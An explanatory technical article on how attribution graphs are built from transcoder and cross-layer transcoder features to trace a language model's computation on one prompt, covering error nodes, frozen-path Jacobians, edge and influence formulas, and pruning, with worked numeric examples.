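# Attribution graphs built from surrogate features: error nodes, Jacobians and stability

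## What is an attribution graph, and why does it use surrogate features?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for pieces of the prompt, internal quantities that were active while the model processed it, and candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node contributed directly to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, use these graphs to form hypotheses about a model's intermediate computations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in its present form.

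Most of the internal nodes are surrogate features (sometimes called replacement features), which are learned, sparsely active units that stand in for part of the model's computation. They come from a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations. Researchers use them instead of the model's own parts because of how language models store information. The resulting graph describes a stand-in for the model, so someone has to check that the stand-in works the way the original does.

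### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. That vector opens the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice, first through attention and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this at token $t$:

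$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (its attention pattern) and copies a linearly transformed version of their streams in those proportions. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are its neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and these determine the probabilities of the next token.

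Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. If a later unit reads the stream linearly, an analyst can split its input into one term per earlier component, which makes a graph of contributions conceivable. The obstacles are the nonlinear steps: the attention patterns, the normalization that rescales the stream before each reading, and above all the MLP neurons.

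### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are hard to use as nodes in such a graph because they tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that neuron activations are also seldom exactly zero, so it is hard to tell when a neuron is really firing.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network encodes as a direction in its activations. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap with others, and a reading of one feature picks up traces of those it overlaps with. *Feature Superposition in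 Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, but a readout that includes a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough. Rarity therefore makes superposition workable for the network, and it also means an analyst can look for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, because, as Shi and colleagues note, perpendicular features also produce them when the features don't line up with the neurons.

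### From describing activations to imitating a computation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) carries out this search. It is a network with one very wide hidden layer, and it learns to reproduce an activation vector $x$ from itself while keeping few hidden units active. The outcome is a decomposition

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

in which $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its activation (zero for most features on any one input), $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The hidden layer is often 32 times as wide as the input or wider.

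In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and built circuits out of their features. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a given behavior. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where they looked for the internal nodes that push the model towards "is" after "The teacher" and towards "are" after "The teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Crowdworkers also found the features easier to interpret than neurons. The node count makes the feature circuits look somewhat smaller than they are, because they included error terms, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

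An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. How the next MLP turned one set of features into another is a different matter, since thousands of neurons may lie in between, each with its own nonlinearity. Marks and colleagues estimated these connections with gradients. The estimates for individual nodes came close to the true effects except in the earliest layers, where a simple gradient came out too low and they averaged over ten gradients instead. Dunefsky and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. Write $z$ for the activation of a feature before the MLP, $z'$ for one after it, and $y$ for the MLP's output. The contribution of the first to the second is then

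$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

and the last factor changes from input to input, because different neurons switch on. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames drives some later feature. It leaves open whether English surnames would do the same, and whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without any such effect.

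A transcoder has the same shape as an SAE and a different target. It receives the MLP's input and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - TC(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term of the loss penalizes a mismatch with the real MLP, and the second penalizes total activation, which keeps most features at zero. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

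Once a transcoder takes the MLP's place, the connection between two features becomes simple. Feature $i$ writes its decoder vector into the stream, a later feature $j$ reads the stream with its encoder vector, and the direct contribution at the same token is

$$z_i \,\left(f_{dec}^{\,i} \cdot f_{enc}^{\,j}\right)$$

The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only the activation $z_i$ varies. Connections that pass through attention are also linear if the analyst fixes the attention patterns at their values on the prompt. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, so the incoming edges add up to the feature's input before the ReLU, not its final activation.

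In a blind comparison on the larger Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. The samples are too small to conclude more than that the two kinds of features are about equally interpretable.

Switching from SAEs to transcoders introduced a new source of error. In a circuit made of SAE features, the model's own MLP still does the computation, even if the SAE describes the result badly. A transcoder graph instead uses a learned function, trained to match the MLP's outputs on a particular body of text. That function can match the MLP on all of that text but compute the outputs differently. Ameisen and colleagues accept that even a surrogate with zero error on its training data might have learned a different function from the MLP's, and might therefore be wrong on unusual inputs.

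### Cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. At layer $\ell$ the encoder computes the feature activations $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

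JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ then sums what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature thus has a separate decoder vector for every layer that it writes to. Training minimizes the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

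$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Because tanh levels off at one, the penalty barely increases when a feature that already fires strongly fires harder. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than to a sum of their strengths.

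CLT features write across layers to make the graph shorter. Several layers in a row may amplify the same signal, which per-layer transcoders represent as a chain of near-identical features. A CLT can represent it as one feature, at the risk of hiding steps that the model really takes. On an example prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. However, a CLT for a model with L layers needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for a two-million-feature CLT on a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a five-million-feature CLT on a model with 9 billion. Their largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's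 commercial models.

They do not treat CLTs, or even surrogate features, as essential. They expect neuron graphs to yield plenty of insight, even though both kinds of transcoder beat raw neurons on their measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper, argues for using neurons. One clear advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, so there is no learned substitute that might compute differently.

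### How the method developed

Sparse feature circuits, introduced in March 2024, used SAE features and error terms as nodes and approximated the edges between them. Two months later, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, inserted both SAEs and transcoders into GPT-2 Small. This made the graph strictly linear through MLPs and through the part of attention that copies information, so the edges no longer had to be approximated. They traced how the model handles brackets, continues a sequence it has seen before, and picks the right name as the indirect object of a sentence. In the same year, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to re-examine a known GPT-2 circuit for "greater than" comparisons. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer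 features, error nodes for whatever the surrogate features miss, a pruning procedure and an interactive viewer.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the public release of a library, circuit-tracer, by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, and a web interface on the platform Neuronpedia where anyone can type a prompt and get a graph. By November 2025 the library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. A later version on the Python Package Index, published from a fork of the library, lists transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters (PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page). Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced a joint review of circuit tracing by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire, EleutherAI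 and Decode. Goodfire also tried CLTs on an already known mechanism. Its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the CLTs found interesting structure, with hints that surrogate models may divide a computation in their own way.

In 2026, researchers extended the method from text to images. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B, which reads both images and text, and included image embeddings in the graph alongside words. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the nouns and adjectives of a caption back to small regions of the picture. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapted the method to FLUX.1, which generates a picture by removing noise in several steps. Their graphs explain less than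 those for language models, because each covers one feature at one layer, position and step rather than the whole image. Other papers focus on the surrogates themselves. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for CLTs and attribution graphs, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduces a new way to divide the active features among the layers of a CLT.

### One finished graph

In the first worked example in *Circuit Tracing*, an 18-layer model is given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a fictional organization. The model completes it with "DAG", which its tokenizer treats as a single token. The simplified diagram shows the prompt at the bottom and the output "DAG" at the top. The boxes in between are supernodes, groups of features that play the same role on this prompt. For instance, three features fire on the word "Digital", each for a different case or context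 of the word. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one box because only the word's first letter matters here and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

Paths run up from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D first, A second and G third. Positive edges lead from these features to a "say DAG" group and to the output. Each word's box also has a direct edge to the output, which represents influence that attention carries without passing through another MLP. Two more boxes have edges to the output, one representing that the text is in the middle of an acronym and the other that this acronym began with an N.

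"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting where the model attends. The method takes attention patterns as given, so the graph would not show this effect. So the word may well matter even though the graph makes it look irrelevant.

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so reducing it to a readable diagram takes several steps. Automatic pruning often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then labels the features, largely by reading passages of text on which they fire, and sorts them into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms for the sorting but found none that covered the groupings they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label and group the features, with useful results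 on 15 reference graphs, but the grouping ignores each feature's layer and position and the flow of influence between features.

### What makes a graph good

Ameisen and colleagues divide the quality of a graph into interpretability, sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness. Interpretability depends on whether the features have meanings a reader can state, whether the supernodes are coherent, and whether the graph is simple enough to follow. They use language models to score features and path length to gauge simplicity, but they rely heavily on their own judgment and leave readers to decide whether the supernodes make sense. Their judgment was sometimes wrong even in simple addition, where they could check a feature against every two-digit problem. They had interpreted one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but found that it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in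 9".

Sufficiency is the extent to which the graph accounts for the model's behavior. The strict test is to run the replacement model, in which transcoders replace all the MLPs with no correction for their errors, and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original model. Less strict tests measure how much of the influence in the graph comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues choose not to apply either kind of test to simplified diagrams like the acronym one, because such diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that respond to a math problem.

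An attribution graph is mechanistically faithful if the model uses the mechanism shown in the graph. To test this, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and compare the effects with those predicted from the graph. A mechanism can pass this test without being strictly necessary for the answer, because several pathways may support the same answer and removing one may change little.

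A graph can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Marks and colleagues cut their circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…") to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand. The circuit was intelligible as an account of how the model tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, but it recovered 0.21 of the model's performance, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every node held at its average. Conversely, a transcoder graph can account for the whole output through steps that the model never performed. Ameisen and colleagues write that it is "difficult to distill this question" of graph quality "to one number".

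## How is the graph computed for one prompt?

The software first runs the language model normally on the prompt and stores the residual stream, the attention patterns, the normalization factors and the output of every MLP. It then passes the stored stream at each layer and token through the transcoder's encoder and records which features are active. The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have on the order of a hundred active features per token. The software uses these recordings to build a version of the model, valid only for this prompt, in which the input to each feature is a linear function of the features before it. The edges of the graph are contributions inside that version.

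### The local replacement model

A transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs perfectly, so the software first measures what is missing. Write $y_c^{\ell}$ for the true output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, and $\hat{y}_c^{\ell}$ for the reconstruction. The error vector is the difference:

$$e_c^{\ell} = y_c^{\ell} - \hat{y}_c^{\ell}$$

The local replacement model is the original model with surrogate features in place of the MLPs and each error vector added back as a constant. Its attention patterns and normalization factors are fixed at the values recorded on the prompt. All its activations and logits then exactly match the original model's on that prompt, but the stored errors and attention patterns would be wrong on a different one.

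In the local replacement model, every feature reads the stream that the original model produced. The plain replacement model has no error correction, so each layer's features read a stream that substitutions in earlier layers have already distorted, and errors can build up across layers.

The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. A transcoder that always output zero would give a local replacement model that matches just as well, because the error vectors would then contain the entire MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Researchers can only test whether the two models work alike by changing the activations.

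Freezing the attention patterns and normalization makes every step linear except the threshold inside each feature. In the original model, a change to one token's stream alters how strongly later tokens attend to it and how much the normalization shrinks it, and neither effect is proportional to the change. With both fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by constant matrices, and normalization only rescales them by constant amounts. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph leaves out any influence a token has on where the model attends.

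### Nodes

The graph has four types of node. Each type has a vector it writes into the residual stream, a vector it uses to read from the stream, or both.

| Node | Writes | Reads with |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding (one per prompt token) | the token's embedding | nothing |
| Feature (one per active feature and position) | its decoder vectors, times its activation | its encoder vector |
| Error (one per layer and position) | the error vector | nothing |
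| Output (one per candidate next token) | nothing | the token's unembedding vector, minus the mean |

A feature that fires on two tokens of the prompt appears as two nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the software computes them by subtraction, which doesn't explain what produced them.

The model uses a token's unembedding vector to compute that token's logit from the final residual stream. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, subtract the mean of all the unembedding vectors from this vector. This removes contributions that change every logit equally, which have no effect on the probabilities. They create output nodes for the most likely next tokens, stopping when these cover 95 percent of the probability or there are ten of them. An analyst can also trace back from another function of the logits. Hanna and colleagues mention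 the difference between two tokens' logits, which helps explain why the model preferred one token to the other.

### The edge formula

An edge measures how much the source contributes directly to the target, without passing through any other feature. Let $s$ be a feature at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and $t$ a feature at a later layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between them as

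$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$ is the target's encoder vector. The frozen-path Jacobian $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ between these two vectors is a matrix of derivatives that links the stream at the source's position to the stream that the target reads.

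The formula sums over layers because a cross-layer feature writes a different vector at each one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that each of these contributions may affect the target, so all of them count toward the edge. A per-layer transcoder feature writes only once, so the sum reduces to the single product that Yang and colleagues use. Embedding and error nodes use the same formula, with the embedding or error vector in place of activation times decoder vector.

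The Jacobian is computed with attention patterns, normalization and MLP outputs held fixed. The first two restrictions come from the local replacement model. Fixing the MLP outputs prevents double counting. If a feature at layer 2 affects one at layer 9 partly by activating a third at layer 5, the graph already has edges from layer 2 to layer 5 and from layer 5 to layer 9. If derivatives also flowed through the MLP at layer 5, the direct edge from layer 2 to layer 9 would include that effect a second time.

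With the MLPs out of the way, information can move from one layer to the next by only two routes. It can stay where it is, in the residual stream, or an attention head can copy it to the same or a later position. The frozen-path Jacobian is the sum over all sequences of such steps:

$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \prod_{i} \pi_i$$

Each path $p$ has $\ell_t - \ell$ steps, and step $i$ has a matrix $\pi_i$. This is the identity matrix for a residual step and $\alpha^{h}\, OV_h$ for a step through head $h$, where $\alpha^{h}$ is the recorded attention weight between the two positions and $OV_h$ is the fixed matrix the head applies to what it copies.

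A two-layer case with one head per layer shows how the paths multiply. Let the source sit at position 1 and the target at position 2, and leave out the normalization constants. Write $V$ and $V'$ for the heads' matrices, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ for their attention weights, and let row vectors multiply from the left. Then

$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \alpha_{1\to2} V + \alpha'_{1\to2} V' + \alpha_{1\to1}\alpha'_{1\to2}\, V V' + \alpha_{1\to2}\alpha'_{2\to2}\, V V'$$

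In the first term, the head in the first layer moves the information and the second layer leaves it unchanged. In the second term, the layers swap roles. In the last two terms, both heads act, one moving the information between positions and the other transforming it in place. A model with dozens of layers and many heads per layer has far too many paths to list, but ordinary differentiation adds them up automatically.

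If the source and target are at the same position, one path between them has only residual steps. Its matrix is the identity, which leaves the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. This dot product does not depend on the prompt, but paths through attention heads depend on the prompt's attention weights.

The finished edge is a single number, so it doesn't show which heads carried the information. If one head raises the target's input and another lowers it, their effects partly cancel in that number. Dunefsky and colleagues kept attention heads as separate nodes on their paths, so their diagrams show which heads were involved but contain more nodes.

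### Why the incoming edges add up

A feature's pre-activation is its input before the threshold, that is, the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream it reads, plus a bias. That stream is itself a sum. With attention frozen, it consists of the token embeddings and all earlier MLP outputs, each transformed by the paths that lead to the target. Call the pre-activation $h_t$ and the bias $b_t$, and shorten the Jacobian's subscripts:

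$$h_t = \sum_{c} \text{Emb}_c^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c,0 \to t} W_{enc,t} \;+\; \sum_{c}\sum_{\ell < \ell_t} \left(y_c^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c,\ell \to t} W_{enc,t} \;+\; b_t$$

Every true MLP output is the reconstruction plus the error. The reconstruction consists of what the active features write and, in many transcoders, a decoder bias:

$$y_c^{\ell} = \sum_{s} a_s W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} + b_{dec}^{\ell} + e_c^{\ell}$$

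In this last sum $s$ runs over the features active at position $c$ that write to layer $\ell$. Substituting the second equation into the first and collecting the terms that belong to each node gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t} + \text{bias terms}$$

where $s$ now runs over every embedding, feature and error node that comes before the target. Ameisen and colleagues print $w_{s \to t}$ in their version of this sum, although the quantity that adds up is the edge weight $A_{s \to t}$, as Yang and colleagues write it. Neither version includes biases. *CLT-Forge* gives a cross-layer transcoder both an encoder and a decoder bias, and for such a transcoder the edges alone fall short of the pre-activation by a constant that no node in the graph represents.

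The edges into a feature sum to its input, so removing an edge's source can change the feature's activation by a different amount than the edge's value. Take a feature with a threshold of zero and two incoming edges, +8 and −3. Its activation is 5. Removing the source of the negative edge raises the activation to 8, a change of 3, which matches the edge's size. Removing the source of the positive edge leaves an input of −3, which switches the feature off, so the activation falls by 5 rather than 8.

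### Backward passes and their cost

The software finds all the edges into one target using backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing derivatives. It places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the stream and backpropagates from there to the bottom of the model. This gives the Jacobian times the encoder vector at every earlier layer and position. The edge from a source node is the dot product of this result with what the node writes. For cross-layer features, the software sums these products over the layers the feature writes to.

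Hanna and Ameisen describe how to compute the graph with the PyTorch library. They detach the attention patterns, normalization denominators and feature activations so that PyTorch treats them as constants during backpropagation. One backward pass from a node then gives every edge into that node, and the software repeats this for each output and feature node. Error and embedding nodes don't need a pass because they have no incoming edges.

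The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features, and the model's backward pass accounts for most of it. Hanna and colleagues point out that the number of active features grows linearly with the length of the prompt. Memory is also a constraint, because the table of edges has a row and a column for every node. With 7,500 features, the feature-to-feature part alone has about 56 million entries. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so circuit-tracer keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

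Hanna and Ameisen cap the graph at the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt of 75 tokens would reach that limit. Because the most influential features aren't known in advance, the software works backward from the outputs. At intervals, it uses the edges found so far to calculate which features have the most influence, and processes those next. In the adaptive version of Ameisen and colleagues, features count as errors if the software hasn't yet computed their incoming edges.

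With this cap, computing a graph takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The package's page on the Python Package Index, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists the same cap of 7,500 as the default, along with a batch size of 256 for backward passes. A graph at the cap therefore needs about 30 batches. Training the transcoders takes far more computation, but one set can be used for any number of prompts.

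### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Graphs built on SAE features have no such exact edges, because the MLP's own neurons lie between one feature and the next. Setting a feature to zero and running the model again measures that feature's effect, but Hanna and colleagues describe this as compute-intensive even for small models because it takes one run per active feature. The usual alternative is to multiply the activation by the gradient, which is faster but less accurate.

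A single neuron shows the problem. Suppose it outputs $\text{ReLU}(z - 3)$, where $z$ is the activation of the earlier feature, and $z = 4$. The output is 1. The gradient is also 1, so the estimated contribution is $4 \times 1 = 4$. But setting $z$ to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0, so the true contribution is 1. Averaging the gradient over values of $z$ between 0 and 4 gives about 0.25, and the estimate becomes $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is correct. Marks and colleagues average gradients to correct the estimate in this way.

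In the local replacement model, a transcoder edge connects an activation to a pre-activation that depends on it linearly. The gradient is therefore constant, and multiplying it by the activation gives exactly the amount that would be removed from the pre-activation if the source were zero. Hanna and Ameisen call these direct effects exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators.

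Transcoder edges are exact only for the local replacement model. The real MLP may respond differently to a small change in its input, because its response depends on its own Jacobian, which isn't used to compute these edges. SAE edges, by contrast, are rough estimates of effects in the original model.

### Influence through the whole graph

Edges capture only direct contributions. A feature early in the model may have a negligible edge to the output but still affect it strongly through the features it activates. To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues compute each node's influence, which accounts for every path from the node to the output.

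They first replace each edge weight with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their total so that they sum to one. The result is a matrix, which they also call $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{u} |A_{u \to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the normalized edges along it. Matrix multiplication adds up these products. The entry of $A^2$ for target $t$ and source $s$ is $\sum_u A_{t,u} A_{u,s}$, which covers every two-step path from $s$ to $t$, and $A^3$ does the same for three-step paths. The total over all lengths is the influence matrix:

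$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*SCAN* (2026), a paper on editing the knowledge stored in language models, derives the same closed form under the condition that the norm of $A$ is below one. The condition is unnecessary for an attribution graph because its edges always lead from an earlier point in the computation to a later one. No path can be longer than the model is deep, so all sufficiently high powers of $A$ are zero. When the graph has several output nodes, a node's score is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

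Besides ranking, the matrix can be used to measure how much of the total flow from the prompt to the output passes through particular features. Hanna and Ameisen did this for features that represent a planned word. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model hasn't yet produced, here "accountant". The share of the flow through features for the planned word tended to be larger when a model correctly chose "an" than when it failed to. The share was never large, which they think is unsurprising because much of the flow probably goes through features that promote both "a" and "an".

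### A five-node example

An example graph has one embedding $E$, two features $A$ and $B$, one error node $R$ and one output $Y$. These letters now name nodes, not the matrices above. The edges are $E \to A$ with weight 4, $A \to B$ with weight 3, $B \to Y$ with weight 2, and $R \to B$, $A \to Y$ and $R \to Y$ with weight 1 each.

The edges into each node happen to total 4. After normalization, $A$ gets its whole input from $E$. Node $B$ gets 0.75 from $A$ and 0.25 from $R$, and $Y$ gets 0.5 from $B$, 0.25 from $A$ and 0.25 from $R$. Following every path to $Y$ gives the influences:

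| Node | Direct | Through other nodes | Influence on $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| $A$ | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0.625 |
| $R$ | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.375 |
| $E$ | none | 1 × 0.625 = 0.625 | 0.625 |

$A$ is half as important as $B$ when only direct edges to the output are counted, but more important when the path from $A$ through $B$ is included. $E$ has no direct edge to the output, but its influence equals $A$'s because everything that $A$ does originates in $E$. The influences of $E$ and $R$, the two nodes without inputs, add up to one. This holds in any such graph with one output, since every path traced back far enough ends at an embedding or an error. Ameisen and colleagues call the embeddings' share, 0.625 here, the replacement score.

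If this example has no biases and the features have thresholds of zero, a node's influence is the fraction of the output lost when that node is set to zero in the local replacement model. $A$, $B$ and $Y$ then all start with the value 4. Setting $A$ to zero leaves $B$ with only the 1 that it gets from $R$, so $B$ contributes 0.5 to the output instead of 2. The output falls to $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$, a loss of 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625, which is $A$'s influence. The same calculation also gives the influences of the other nodes.

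The agreement depends on every edge being positive. If only the edge $A \to Y$ changes, from 1 to −1.5, the output becomes $2 - 1.5 + 1 = 1.5$. When the experimenter sets $A$ to zero again, $B$ contributes 0.5 and $R$ contributes 1, so the output is still 1.5. Node $A$ has no net effect because its direct contribution of −1.5 cancels the 1.5 it adds through $B$. Its calculated influence still rises from 0.625 to 0.667, because taking the absolute value turns the −1.5 edge into 1.5.

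Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In the altered example, this gives $A$ an influence of 0.5, which is still far from its true net effect, and removes the inhibition from the calculation. A high influence therefore means that strong paths run from a node to the output. A reader has to check the signed edges to find out whether those paths support the output, oppose it or cancel out.

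Absolute values are still a reasonable choice for deciding what to keep. A feature that suppresses a wrong answer is part of the mechanism, and so are two pathways that offset each other, but with signed sums they could vanish from the graph. However, a node's influence is not a prediction of how removing it would change the output.

### Pruning

Ameisen and colleagues prune nodes first, then edges. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output, stopping when these account for about 80 percent of the total influence of all nodes. They then recompute the influence of the remaining nodes and score each edge by multiplying its normalized weight by the influence of the node it leads into. They keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98 percent of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about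 500.

Simpler rules keep or discard each edge without regard to what lies beyond it. Yang and colleagues discard edges whose absolute weight is below a small cutoff. Dunefsky and colleagues work back from a chosen feature and keep only the largest contributors at each step. Both rules can discard a weak edge that begins an important chain.

In the five-node example with all edges positive, the influences sum to 2.125, and 80 percent of that is 1.7. Nodes $A$ and $E$ together reach 1.25, and $B$ brings the total to 1.75, so the rule keeps these three and drops the error node $R$. Read literally, the published pseudocode stops just before the threshold and would also drop $B$, but this difference hardly matters among hundreds of nodes. The software then renormalizes the remaining edges, which raises $A$'s influence from 0.625 to 1. In the pruned diagram, the output follows entirely from $E$,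 although $R$ supplied a quarter of the direct input to both $B$ and $Y$ before pruning.

The example also shows why the 80 percent doesn't mean 80 percent of the output. Influence that passes along a chain counts once at every node on it, which is how the influences can sum to more than one. To measure what pruning loses, Ameisen and colleagues use the completeness score, roughly the share of the input to influential nodes that doesn't come from errors, and they count pruned nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt they report these values:

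| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning loses little completeness at first. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. These figures come from a single prompt, but they are consistent with the general estimate of Ameisen and colleagues that pruning can remove about nine-tenths of the nodes for a 20 percent loss of completeness.

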